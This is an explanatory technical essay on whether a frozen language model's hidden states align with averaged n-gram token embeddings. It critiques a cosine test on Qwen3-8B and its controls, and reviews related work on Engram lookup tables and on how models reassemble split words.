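# Testing whether a frozen language model's hidden states encode local lexical structure: cosine alignment with shuffled and random-token controls

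## Tokens, embeddings, hidden states and cosine similarity

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. To do this, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it changes step by step. These numbers result from training and nobody assigns them a meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what information they carry. One method that takes little computation is to measure the angle between a vector from the middle of the model and a vector of known origin. Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, did this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that its internal vectors point measurably towards the average of the last few input tokens. The significance of such a finding depends on some basic properties of the vectors and the angle.

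### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Qwen3 models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. Their vocabulary has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Frequent words have their own tokens, while rarer words are split into several. For example, the phrase "the Eiffel Tower" might become four tokens: "the", "Eiff", "el" and "Tower".

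The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix $E$, a table with one row for each vocabulary entry and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the model. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists widths from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3, with 4,096 for several models of about seven billion parameters. The token $x_t$ at position $t$ has the token embedding $e_t = E[x_t]$, which is its row of the table. This row does not depend on the position or on the other tokens. For example, "el" gets the same vector after "Eiff" as after "chap", so the embedding carries no information about the actual neighbours beyond what one could guess from "el" alone.

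Qwen3-8B's layers add context to each token's vector. The model is a decoder-only transformer, so each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. Each of its 36 layers has two parts. The attention part reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions and copies information from them into the current one. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the existing vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of very small transformers, treats this sum as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that all layers read from and write to.

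The hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$ is the value of the sum at that point:

$$h_t^l = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a_t^k + m_t^k\right)$$

Here $a_t^k$ is the update from the attention part of layer $k$, and $m_t^k$ is the update from its MLP. GPT-2 and some other older models also add a position vector at the start, but Qwen3 handles position inside attention, so the formula needs no extra term. Qwen3 layers use a normalized copy of the vector as input, which leaves the sum itself unchanged.

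At the position of "el", information about "Eiff" can arrive only through the attention updates, since attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The embedding of "el" itself is in the hidden state from the start. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that a few attention heads (the units that run in parallel within an attention part) and MLP neurons do this by reading information in and writing out its negative. Unless $e_t$ is deleted this way, it stays a term of the sum at every layer, so we should expect some resemblance between a hidden state and its own token's embedding before measuring anything.

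An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and Qu and colleagues represent one by a plain average of embeddings, the n-gram feature:

$$g_{t,n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} e_{t-k}$$

For $n=2$ at the position of "el", the average is the midpoint between the embeddings of "Eiff" and "el". The current token is always one of the $n$ terms. The average does not depend on token order, so "Eiff, el" and "el, Eiff" give the same vector.

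Qu and colleagues use a frozen model, meaning a trained model whose weights stay fixed during the study. Its hidden states still vary with the text. Because the weights are fixed, any structure they find must come from the original training, not from the experiment.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

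Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, gives an example with hand-picked vectors: $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $C=(0,1)$. All three have length one, so the dot product is already the cosine. For $A$ and $B$ it is $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, and for $A$ and $C$ it is 0. If $B$ becomes five times as long, its cosine with $A$ is still 0.8. Cosine ignores length, which helps when only the pattern of the numbers matters but discards any information the length carries.

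Cosine similarity depends on the choice of origin. Adding the offset $(10,10)$ to both vectors in Kulkarni's perpendicular pair gives $(11,10)$ and $(10,11)$, which raises their cosine from 0 to $220/221$, or about 0.995, even though the difference between the vectors is unchanged. This is a practical concern because the vectors of language models often share a large common component, a property known as anisotropy.

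Cosine similarity also depends partly on the choice of axes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, but stretching one axis can change them. Tripling the second coordinate, for example, lowers the cosine of $A$ and $B$ from 0.8 to about 0.41. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied linear recommendation models, in which the predicted score for a user and a film is the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Multiplying one coordinate by ten in every user vector and dividing it by ten in every film vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between films. One common training objective does not favour any such scaling over another. In a special case, they found a scaling permitted by this objective that makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero.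 A second objective, which penalizes the size of the two sets of vectors separately, permits only rotations, which do not affect the cosines.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the fault lies with embeddings whose training leaves their angles unconstrained, and that the problem disappears once all vectors must have length one. A transformer falls between these cases. According to Elhage and colleagues, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, and rotation preserves cosines. Stretching one axis would change Qwen3's behaviour. Each layer divides its copy of the vector by a measure of the vector's overall size, which the stretch would change by a different amount for each vector, so the weights could not fully compensate. The cosines are therefore not arbitrary in the way Steck and colleagues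 describe. But next-token training does not score the angle between a hidden state and an input embedding, so that angle may not track anything of interest.

To judge whether a cosine is large, we need to know what values chance would give. Random vectors can form any angle in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a vector of length one add up to 1, so if its direction in $d$ dimensions is random, each squared coordinate averages $1/d$, because no coordinate is special. If we rotate the axes so that the other vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate, which is positive as often as negative and has an average square of $1/d$. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) proves along similar lines that the cosine has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The typical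 size of a chance cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is $1/64$, or about 0.016, for a width of 4,096. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) simulated this at roughly 8,000 dimensions, the width of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and found a 99.9% range of ±0.036, as the formula predicts.

With this yardstick one can put numbers on the resemblance between a hidden state and its own token. Suppose the updates up to some layer add up to a vector that is perpendicular to $e_t$ and $r$ times as long. Then

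$$\cos(h_t^l, e_t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

This gives a cosine of 0.71 when the updates are as long as the embedding, 0.32 when they are three times as long, and 0.10 when they are ten times as long. Even 0.10 is more than six times the typical chance value at width 4,096, and in this example it arises only because the layers do not erase the embedding.

The chance value assumes that directions are spread evenly, but in real models they are not. Luisto computed the cosine between all pairs of input embeddings in the smallest GPT-2 and found a mean of 0.27. Evenly spread directions in the same number of dimensions would give a mean of 0, with individual cosines typically deviating from it by 0.036. A comparison with random directions is therefore far too easy to pass, so a useful baseline has to come from the model's own vectors.

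### Tied and untied embeddings

To predict the next token after the last layer, the model multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. Each dot product is the score of one candidate token. A model's embeddings are called tied if it reuses the embedding matrix $E$ as the output matrix, and untied if it learns a separate one.

The main reason to tie embeddings is to reduce the parameter count. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of models with a 131,000-token vocabulary, explains that the 3-billion-parameter version ties its embeddings so that they do not dominate the parameter count. At its width of 3,072, a second matrix would add about 0.4 billion parameters. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions have untied embeddings.

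Qwen3 follows the same pattern. The architecture table in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* marks the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models as tied and the 8B, 14B and 32B models as untied, and a list of checkpoints in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) matches it. The first version of *NGM* wrongly described the whole family as untied.

Weight tying affects any comparison between hidden states and input embeddings. In a tied model, training pushes the final hidden state at "el" towards a high dot product with the row of $E$ for "Tower", so late hidden states and input embeddings have to share a coordinate system. Qwen3-8B is untied, so training does not directly push its hidden states towards its input embeddings, and shared weights cannot explain any resemblance between them. A curve measured on the 8B model may not hold for the tied 4B model, particularly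 near the output.

Even in an untied model, the input embedding contributes directly to the output. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the output matrix. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which. A full transformer still has this direct path, and it seems to help with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Keeping at least part of $e_t$ intact through the final layer can therefore reduce the training loss.

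### Three meanings of "encodes"

Researchers often write that hidden states "encode" some property, and the word can make three claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that the hidden state contains the information, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could recover the property from it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) notes that an invertible linear map preserves all the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosines. A low cosine is therefore not evidence that the information is missing.

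A more specific claim is that a stated method can read the information from the hidden states. The usual method is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property. Ethayarajh (2019) states the premise in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which is that if a simple linear model can learn to predict a property accurately, the representations already contained it. Cosine similarity with a fixed vector is a much narrower method because it has no trained part and measures alignment with a single direction that the researcher chose in advance.

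Cosine similarity can miss information about a neighbouring token that the hidden state contains, because an attention head multiplies the neighbour's vector by learned matrices before adding the result to the residual stream. That result often occupies only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream. Suppose a head at "el" adds $R\,e_{t-1}$, where $e_{t-1}$ is the embedding of "Eiff" and $R$ maps it into a part of the space that token embeddings hardly use. The hidden state then identifies "Eiff", and a linear probe could learn to undo $R$, but the cosine between the hidden state and the original embedding of "Eiff" would be near zero.

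The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that its predictions would change if the information were removed. Testing this requires an intervention, which means removing or altering the component in question, running the remaining layers and checking whether the output changes. Probes and cosines can't establish the claim because they only measure the hidden states, which may contain information the model no longer uses. If nothing deletes what an early layer wrote to the residual stream, it remains readable even after the last layer that uses it.

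Qwen3-8B's hidden states almost certainly carry information about neighbouring tokens. A model that used only the current token could not predict better than a table of which token follows which, and Qwen3-8B does far better than that. It is less clear whether the raw cosine between a hidden state and an average of input embeddings detects any of this information, or mostly reflects the current token and whatever direction the model's vectors share.

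## How the alignment test works and what it found in Qwen3-8B

Qu and colleagues propose NGM (N-gram Memory), a module that adds n-gram features to the hidden states of a frozen model at two of its layers, and they report small average gains on benchmarks. The features are averages of input embeddings, while the hidden states have already passed through part of the network, so it is not obvious that adding one to the other would help. They use the alignment test as evidence that the two kinds of vector are compatible.

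### The procedure

The test needs a text of $T$ tokens, a window size $n$ and a frozen model. It has six steps:

1. Look up the embedding $e_t$ of every token in the text.
2. Put $n-1$ zero vectors before the first embedding, so that the windows at the start of the text are full too.
3. Compute the n-gram feature $g_{t,n}$ at each position by averaging the current embedding and the $n-1$ vectors before it.
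4. Run the model on the text and record the hidden state $h_t^l$ at every position after layer $l$.
5. Compute the cosine between the hidden state and the feature at each position, and take the mean over all positions. This mean is the alignment of the layer:

$$A_n^l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\left(h_t^l,\, g_{t,n}\right)$$

6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer. The features stay the same throughout, so any change in the score from layer to layer comes from the hidden states.

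Cosine ignores vector length, so dividing by $n$ in step 3 doesn't change the score. The zero vectors also have little effect. With $n=2$, the feature at the first position is half of $e_1$, which has the same direction as $e_1$, so the test compares the first hidden state with only its own token.

The lengths of the individual embeddings do matter, because their average points more towards the longer ones. For example, if the embedding of "Eiff" is perpendicular to that of "el" and twice as long, their average has a cosine of 0.89 with "Eiff" and only 0.45 with "el". An n-gram feature therefore gives its tokens equal weight only if their embeddings have equal lengths.

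The two controls keep the hidden states and replace the features. The position-shuffled control pairs each hidden state with a feature from another position in the text. The random-token control pairs it with a feature built from tokens from outside the text. If the actual score is higher than the shuffled one, the hidden states match the features at their own positions better than features from elsewhere in the text.

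*Beyond N-gram* (2026) uses a similar measure, the mean cosine at each layer between the current token's embedding $e_t$ and either the attention output $a_t^l$ or the MLP output $m_t^l$. This is equivalent to a window of one token, but it compares the embedding with these updates rather than with the running sum, which already contains $e_t$.

### A small example

Let the whole text be "Eiff", "el", "Tower", and let the window size be 2. In a made-up model with three-dimensional vectors, the embeddings are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The features are:

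- at "Eiff", $(0.5,\,0,\,0)$, because the other member of the window is a zero vector
- at "el", $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$
- at "Tower", $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$

Suppose the hidden states after some layer are $(6,2,3)$, $(3,6,2)$ and $(2,3,6)$. Each has length 7 and points mostly towards its own token. At "el", the dot product with the feature is $3 \times 0.5 + 6 \times 0.5 = 4.5$. The feature has length 0.707, so the cosine is $4.5/(7 \times 0.707)$, or 0.909. The same calculation gives 0.857 at "Eiff" and 0.909 at "Tower". The alignment is the mean of the three cosines, 0.892.

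To compute a shuffled score, we can give each hidden state the feature of the next position and give "Tower" the feature of "Eiff". The cosines are now 0.808, 0.808 and 0.286. Their mean is 0.634, which is 71% of the actual score, even though every hidden state has the wrong feature. The shuffled score is this high because all the coordinates in the example are positive or zero, so every hidden state points partly in the direction of every feature. Features along a fourth axis that these hidden states do not use would score 0, and comparing against them would make the actual score look much more impressive than comparing against shuffled features does.

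### The scores at layers 2 and 15

Qu and colleagues plot the actual score and both controls across the layers of Qwen3-8B, and the actual score is clearly the highest. They give exact means for decoder layers 2 and 15 of 36, where they insert the module. They chose these layers partly based on results from Engram, an earlier system with trained n-gram vectors. Layer 2 comes before the model has done much computation on local patterns, and layer 15 comes late enough for the hidden states to include context. The first three rows of the table are their means, and the other rows are calculated from them.

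| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual features | 0.312 | 0.137 |
| Position-shuffled features | 0.172 | 0.084 |
| Random-token features | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Actual minus random | 0.298 | 0.129 |
| Shuffled minus random | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Actual minus shuffled | 0.140 | 0.053 |
| Share of the actual–random gap that survives the shuffle | 53% | 59% |

A cosine of 0.312 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, and 0.137 to about 82 degrees. Both cosines are still far above the typical chance value of 0.016, so the hidden states partly align with the n-gram features.

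It is less clear how much of this alignment reflects the local n-gram. At layer 2, actual features score 0.298 higher than random ones, and features from the wrong positions still score 0.158 higher. So 53% of the alignment above the random baseline at layer 2, and 59% at layer 15, does not depend on which feature is paired with which hidden state. The part that does depend on position is 0.140 at layer 2 and 0.053 at layer 15.

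The position-dependent part also shrinks faster with depth. It falls by 62% between the two layers, while the part that remains after shuffling falls by 52%.

Qu and colleagues conclude that the embedding space preserves local n-gram structure compatible with the hidden states. The difference between the actual and shuffled scores supports a modest version of this claim. The much larger difference between the actual and random scores adds little support, because most of that difference would remain even if every feature were in the wrong place.

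The shuffled score also matters for the module, which uses the same cosine as a gate. It multiplies each feature by its cosine with the hidden state, sets negative values to zero and adds a fraction of the result to the hidden state. Qu and colleagues expect the gate to suppress unrelated features, but at layer 2 a feature from the wrong position still has a mean cosine of 0.172. The gate would favour the right feature but still give a wrong one an average weight of at least 0.172, since setting negative values to zero can only raise the mean.

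### The cross-position matrix

The test uses only one feature for each hidden state. Qu and colleagues also compare every hidden state with every feature in the text, which gives a table of $T \times T$ cosines:

$$C_{ij} = \cos\left(h_i^l,\, g_{j,n}\right)$$

For the three-token example, the table looks like this:

| | Feature at "Eiff" | Feature at "el" | Feature at "Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at "Eiff" | 0.857 | 0.808 | 0.505 |
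| Hidden state at "el" | 0.429 | 0.909 | 0.808 |
| Hidden state at "Tower" | 0.286 | 0.505 | 0.909 |

The diagonal cells contain the matching pairs, and their mean, 0.892, is the alignment. The mean of the other six cells is 0.557, so the ratio of the two means is 1.60.

The matrix also shows what a position shuffle measures. Suppose we compute all the features first and then put them in a random order, with every order equally likely. A given hidden state then receives each of the $T$ features with probability $1/T$. The expected shuffled score is therefore the mean of the whole matrix:

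$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shuffled score}] = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} C_{ij}$$

A random order leaves one feature in its original place on average, however long the text is. If we exclude all orders that leave any feature in place, each hidden state is paired with one of the other $T-1$ features with equal probability, and the expected score is the off-diagonal mean. In the example, the expected score is 0.668 when all orders are allowed and 0.557 with this exclusion. The choice hardly matters for longer texts, because the two scores differ by the gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal means, divided by $T$. With a gap of 0.14 and a text of 100 tokens, the difference is 0.0014.

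We can go one step further by dividing every vector by its length, so that each cosine becomes a dot product. Write $\hat h_i$ and $\hat g_j$ for the rescaled vectors and $\bar h$ and $\bar g$ for their averages over the text. The mean of all pairwise dot products is the dot product of the averages, so the expected shuffled score is simply $\bar h \cdot \bar g$. It depends only on the average direction of the hidden states and the average direction of the features, and any detail about individual positions drops out. The actual score then splits exactly into two parts:

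$$A_n^l = \bar h \cdot \bar g + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat h_t - \bar h)\cdot(\hat g_t - \bar g)$$

The second part is a covariance, which is positive when a hidden state tends to differ from the average hidden state in the same direction as its feature differs from the average feature. Only this part can be evidence that a hidden state reflects its own neighbourhood. In the example, the first part is 0.668 and the second is 0.223. If Qu and colleagues shuffled finished features within each text, the first part is about 0.172 and the second about 0.140 at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B.

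### The measured ratios

For samples of code, mathematics and general knowledge, Qu and colleagues report ratios of diagonal to off-diagonal means between 1.27 and 2.42 at the two layers, with the strongest pattern in the knowledge sample. At these ratios, features from the wrong position score on average between 79% and 41% as high as features from the right one. The ratios of mean actual to mean shuffled scores in the main test are similar, at 1.81 for layer 2 and 1.63 for layer 15.

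The derivation predicts this agreement if the control shuffled finished features. In that case, the off-diagonal mean and the shuffled score estimate the same quantity, so the matrix is not independent evidence for locality. The matrix does show the variation between kinds of text, and the heatmaps show where the high cosines are.

Qu and colleagues describe the interactions as predominantly local, but a ratio of means is weak support for that because it treats a feature one position away the same as one 500 positions away. Neighbouring features share tokens, so we should expect high cosines next to the diagonal as well. With a window of three, the features at "el" and "Tower" share two of their three tokens. Averaging the cosines separately for each distance $i-j$ would show how far the match extends. The sign of the distance matters too, because attention gives a hidden state access to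 earlier tokens but not later ones.

A ratio of means also does not measure how often the right feature is the best match. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, made a related comparison in six models. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the end of a 256-token text with its own final value and with the final values from 1,023 other texts. From the first layer they measured, the state was closer to its own final value than to the average alternative, but many individual alternatives were closer still. By straight-line distance, five of the six models had hundreds of closer alternatives through much of their depth.

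Mudarisov and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the alternatives point in evenly spread directions in $D$ dimensions, so their cosines with the hidden state scatter around zero by about $1/\sqrt{D}$. If the correct vector's cosine is positive but much smaller than $1/\sqrt{D}$, it is above the average for the alternatives, but almost half of them still have a higher cosine.

Whether this happens with n-gram features depends on how widely the off-diagonal cosines vary. If they varied only by the chance value of 0.016, the gap of 0.140 at layer 2 would be about nine times that variation, and the right feature would almost always have the highest cosine. The gap of 0.053 at layer 15 would be a little over three times the variation, so in a long text some wrong features would have higher cosines than the right one. The real variation is probably larger, because texts repeat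 tokens and neighbouring features overlap. A direct check would count, for each hidden state, how many features in the text have a higher cosine than its own.

The heatmaps come from Qwen3-8B with the module inserted, whereas the main test used the original model. The module adds a multiple of $g_{t,n}$ to $h_t^l$, which raises the cosine between them and so strengthens the diagonal. At the default strength of 0.1, a hidden state's cosine with a feature of the same norm would rise from 0.312 to 0.340. The effect would be smaller for a feature with a smaller norm and larger if two window sizes were used at once.

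The direct effect is probably modest, but its size depends on where the hidden states were recorded. If Qu and colleagues recorded the layer 2 states before the module changed them, those states match the original model's. The layer 15 states still differ, because layers 3 to 15 process the altered output of layer 2. The ratios are therefore not clean measurements of the frozen model alone, but it would be easy to repeat them without the module.

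### Word order

The n-gram feature ignores token order, so the test can only show which tokens are near a position, not how they are arranged. With a window of three words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same feature at the last word. Qu and colleagues list this as a limitation in the first version of their paper, noting that the module may mishandle phrases whose meaning depends on order or does not follow from their parts.

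The hidden states at the end of the two phrases differ because one is at "man" and the other at "dog". But both tokens are in the average, so a hidden state that mostly reflects its current token can score equally well in both cases. A test of order would need a feature that treats positions in the window differently, most simply by weighting them unequally, such as two thirds for the current token and one third for the previous one. Reversing the weights would give a second feature, and one could check which of the two the hidden state matches better.

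Because the feature is an average of its tokens' embeddings, it also doesn't reflect how often those tokens appeared side by side in training. "Eiff" followed by "el" gets a feature by the same formula as two tokens that have never occurred together.

### Missing details

Qu and colleagues do not describe the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it exactly. The code listing in their appendix implements the module, not the measurement. Several choices could change the numbers:

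- **Window size.** The module uses windows of two and three tokens together. The reported means could be for either size or for an average of both. Suppose a hidden state contains only its current token and all embeddings are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine would then be 0.71 for a window of two and 0.58 for a window of three.
- **Shuffling.** The control may have moved finished features, as the derivation above assumes, or moved the tokens before averaging, which would also break up the n-grams. It may have stayed within one text or mixed several. If it mixed texts, the shuffled features would lose the topic as well as the position, and the gap between actual and shuffled scores would no longer measure position alone.
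- **Random tokens.** A uniform draw from Qwen3's vocabulary would consist mostly of rare tokens. A draw by frequency would include many commas and common words, which real texts also contain. The figures of 53% and 59% depend on this baseline, and a higher random score would lower them.
- **Texts and spread.** Qu and colleagues do not name the texts behind the means, the number of samples or the variation between them.

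Uğur, Qi and Chen (2026), in *DTS*, used a similar control to test whether neighbouring positions have similar query and key vectors, which determine where attention reads from. They ran two models on 50 books and 50 stretches of Wikipedia text at three lengths, from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They then compared the cosine between adjacent vectors with the cosine after putting the same vectors in random order. Mean cosines were between 0.878 and 0.900 for adjacent queries and between 0.835 and 0.864 for adjacent keys. All were higher than the shuffled values, both for the books and for the Wikipedia text.

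Uğur and colleagues shuffled vectors that the model had already computed, so their control changes only which vectors are adjacent. This makes clear which explanation the control rules out.

The lack of a reported spread matters most at layer 15, where the actual and shuffled means differ by only 0.053. If the difference between a position's actual and shuffled cosines had a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean difference over 100 independent positions would have a standard error of 0.01, putting 0.053 about five standard errors from zero. But positions in one text are not independent, because they share a topic and many tokens. If the means came from a few texts, the difference could vary considerably with the choice of texts, as the range of ratios from 1.27 to 2.42 suggests.

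## The case that the alignment reflects stored local patterns

Qu and colleagues explain the gap between the actual and control scores by memory. They describe the token embedding space as a "non-parametric memory substrate", meaning that a model's existing embeddings can serve as a store of local patterns with nothing new to train. Their examples are names, repeated identifiers, units and set phrases, which a standard transformer has to rebuild from their tokens at every occurrence. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

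1. Recurrence: many names and phrases recur in nearly the same form, so a few adjacent tokens are enough to determine what they stand for.
2. Assembly: a transformer has no table in which to look these patterns up, so its early layers assemble each one from its tokens. The result ends up in the hidden state at the pattern's last token.
3. Compatibility: the assembled result stays in roughly the same coordinates as the input embeddings, so one can read it from the hidden state without training a probe.
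4. Averaging: the average of the pattern's token embeddings points towards the assembled result.

If all four hold, a hidden state should match the n-gram feature at its own position better than features from elsewhere, which is what Qu and colleagues found. Recurrence, assembly and compatibility have good evidence behind them, mostly from studies that did not use n-gram features. Averaging has much less support, and the argument fails without it.

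### Engram's lookup tables

The main evidence for recurrence comes from Engram, the system whose layer choices Qu and colleagues partly followed. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, gave language models the lookup table that ordinary transformers lack, and trained the tables and the models together. Engram does the following at each position:

1. It replaces each token with a normalized version, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This shrinks a 128,000-token vocabulary by 23%.
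2. It takes the last two and the last three normalized tokens and looks up vectors for each sequence. Even the smaller vocabulary allows almost ten billion pairs, so a hash function assigns each sequence to a row of a much smaller table, and unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, so two sequences are unlikely to share all their rows.
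3. It joins the retrieved rows into one vector $u_t$ and compares this with the hidden state to get a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K u_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

4. It multiplies $W_V u_t$ by the gate, mixes in results from a few earlier positions and adds the outcome to the residual stream.

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the tables and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. RMSNorm rescales a vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, if we ignore any learned scale factors, so the gate equals $\sigma(\sqrt{d}\,\cos(h_t, W_K u_t))$. The gate in NGM is also a function of a cosine, but in Engram $u_t$ is a learned vector for particular tokens in a particular order, and $W_K$ translates it into the coordinates of the hidden state. Qu and colleagues replace the learned vector with an average and leave out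 the translation, so Engram's success is no evidence for compatibility or averaging.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which the MLP part of a layer is split into many small networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few. One model has 72 experts. The other has 55 and uses the 5.7 billion parameters saved for Engram lookup tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. The Engram model scored 60.4% against 57.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 55.9% against 50.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In smaller models, prediction loss was lowest when 20–25% of the parameters inactive for any given token were in the tables instead of in experts. These results suggest that ordinary text repeats itself enough for some lookup to be more useful than extra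 experts.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the tables in the trained model. Its score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell to 29% of the original, while its score on the reading comprehension test C3 fell only to 93%. They caution that the model had never run without its tables in training, so some of the loss may be due to disruption. They also found that the gate opens at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". These examples are selective, because the model computes eight gates for each token and they displayed the values that best matched such patterns.

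Cheng and colleagues base their argument on assembly on an example from earlier work. The earlier researchers applied Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt so that the model generates a description of it, to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model's descriptions referred to a country up to layer 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. If an ordinary model needs six layers to identify her, a model with a table should identify her in fewer.

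Two measurements fit this prediction. The logit lens applies the output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if it were the last. With this method, the Engram model's early layers gave predictions closer to its final prediction than the early layers of the model without tables gave to theirs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the hidden states for different inputs are within each model, then scores how well those similarities match between the models. At the last tokens of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the other model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that with the tables, the early layers don't have to rebuild local patterns.

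That explanation is reasonable, but CKA compares only the states that layers produce and doesn't measure the computation behind them. A large amount of extra information added at layer 2 could make states typical of later layers appear earlier, even if the layers still rebuilt everything they did before. A placement test gives the explanation some further support. In a 12-layer model, adding a single Engram module at layer 2 lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and placing it deeper helped less, as expected if assembly happens early.

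Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, report that DeepSeek has adopted Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but their own reproduction helped only a small model. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text fell from 23.19 to 22.29 with a 340-million-parameter transformer but rose slightly, from 15.57 to 15.60, with a one-billion-parameter one. Their own variant also worked well in the middle layers, which fits poorly with the idea that the benefit comes from reducing the early layers' work.

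Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, did find that Engram improved models of two billion parameters by about 0.8 percentage points on average over five tasks. Their own module gained 1.4 points, and their logit lens and CKA results agree with those of Cheng and colleagues. But Lngram looks up short sequences of codes computed from hidden states and never uses token identities. If a table without tokens also makes states typical of later layers appear earlier, the layer comparison can't show that the early layers were processing lexical patterns in particular.

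### How models reassemble split words

Experiments on ordinary models test assembly more directly. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) artificially split words that have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, its hidden state at "ts" should come to resemble the embedding of "cats". At each of the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, they found the vocabulary entry whose input embedding had the highest dot product with the hidden state at the last piece. The share of words for which this entry matched the original word rose after layer 4 and peaked at more than 80% at layer 15. For 93.2% of words, the entry matched in at least one layer.

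Kaplan and colleagues used Llama2-7B's input embedding matrix to identify a word from a hidden state halfway through the model, without any additional training. This supports compatibility between the hidden states and the input embeddings, as well as word assembly.

Names and rare words usually have no token of their own, so their hidden states can't be compared with a whole-word embedding. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to ask the model to repeat a word given only the hidden state at its last piece. With states from layers 5 to 7, it succeeded for 64% of words. For 22.6%, no layer's state was enough, so the model may not store every word it can read.

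The best evidence that the model recognizes stored words, and doesn't merely mix adjacent tokens, comes from comparing real words with nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues made the nonwords by recombining the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping typical first pieces first and typical last pieces last. A simple classifier that used the hidden state at the last piece to distinguish words from nonwords was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%. The hidden state therefore changes detectably when a sequence completes a known word.

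Much of the whole-word information seems to come from the MLPs. Some MLP updates, in about 5% of layers, already matched the whole word's embedding. When Kaplan and colleagues set these updates to zero, the share of split words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect. The model also uses this information to answer questions. When asked for the capitals of countries whose names had been split, it was right 88% of the time with no updates removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after the matching updates were removed.

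Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared the late hidden state of a split word with the state the same word produces as a single token. In Llama2-7B, "po" + "or" gave a cosine of 0.91, while "err" + "or" gave only 0.48. They then copied the attention output at the last piece from a successful run into a failed one, one layer at a time. Copying it at the model's second layer moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the successful run's word, more than at any other layer. When two words shared their first piece instead, the MLP output of the same layer had the largest effect.

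Attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested. In those with rotary position encoding, which Qwen3 also uses, most of the process took between one and five layers. If the same holds for Qwen3-8B, layer 2 would fall within this process and layer 15 well after it.

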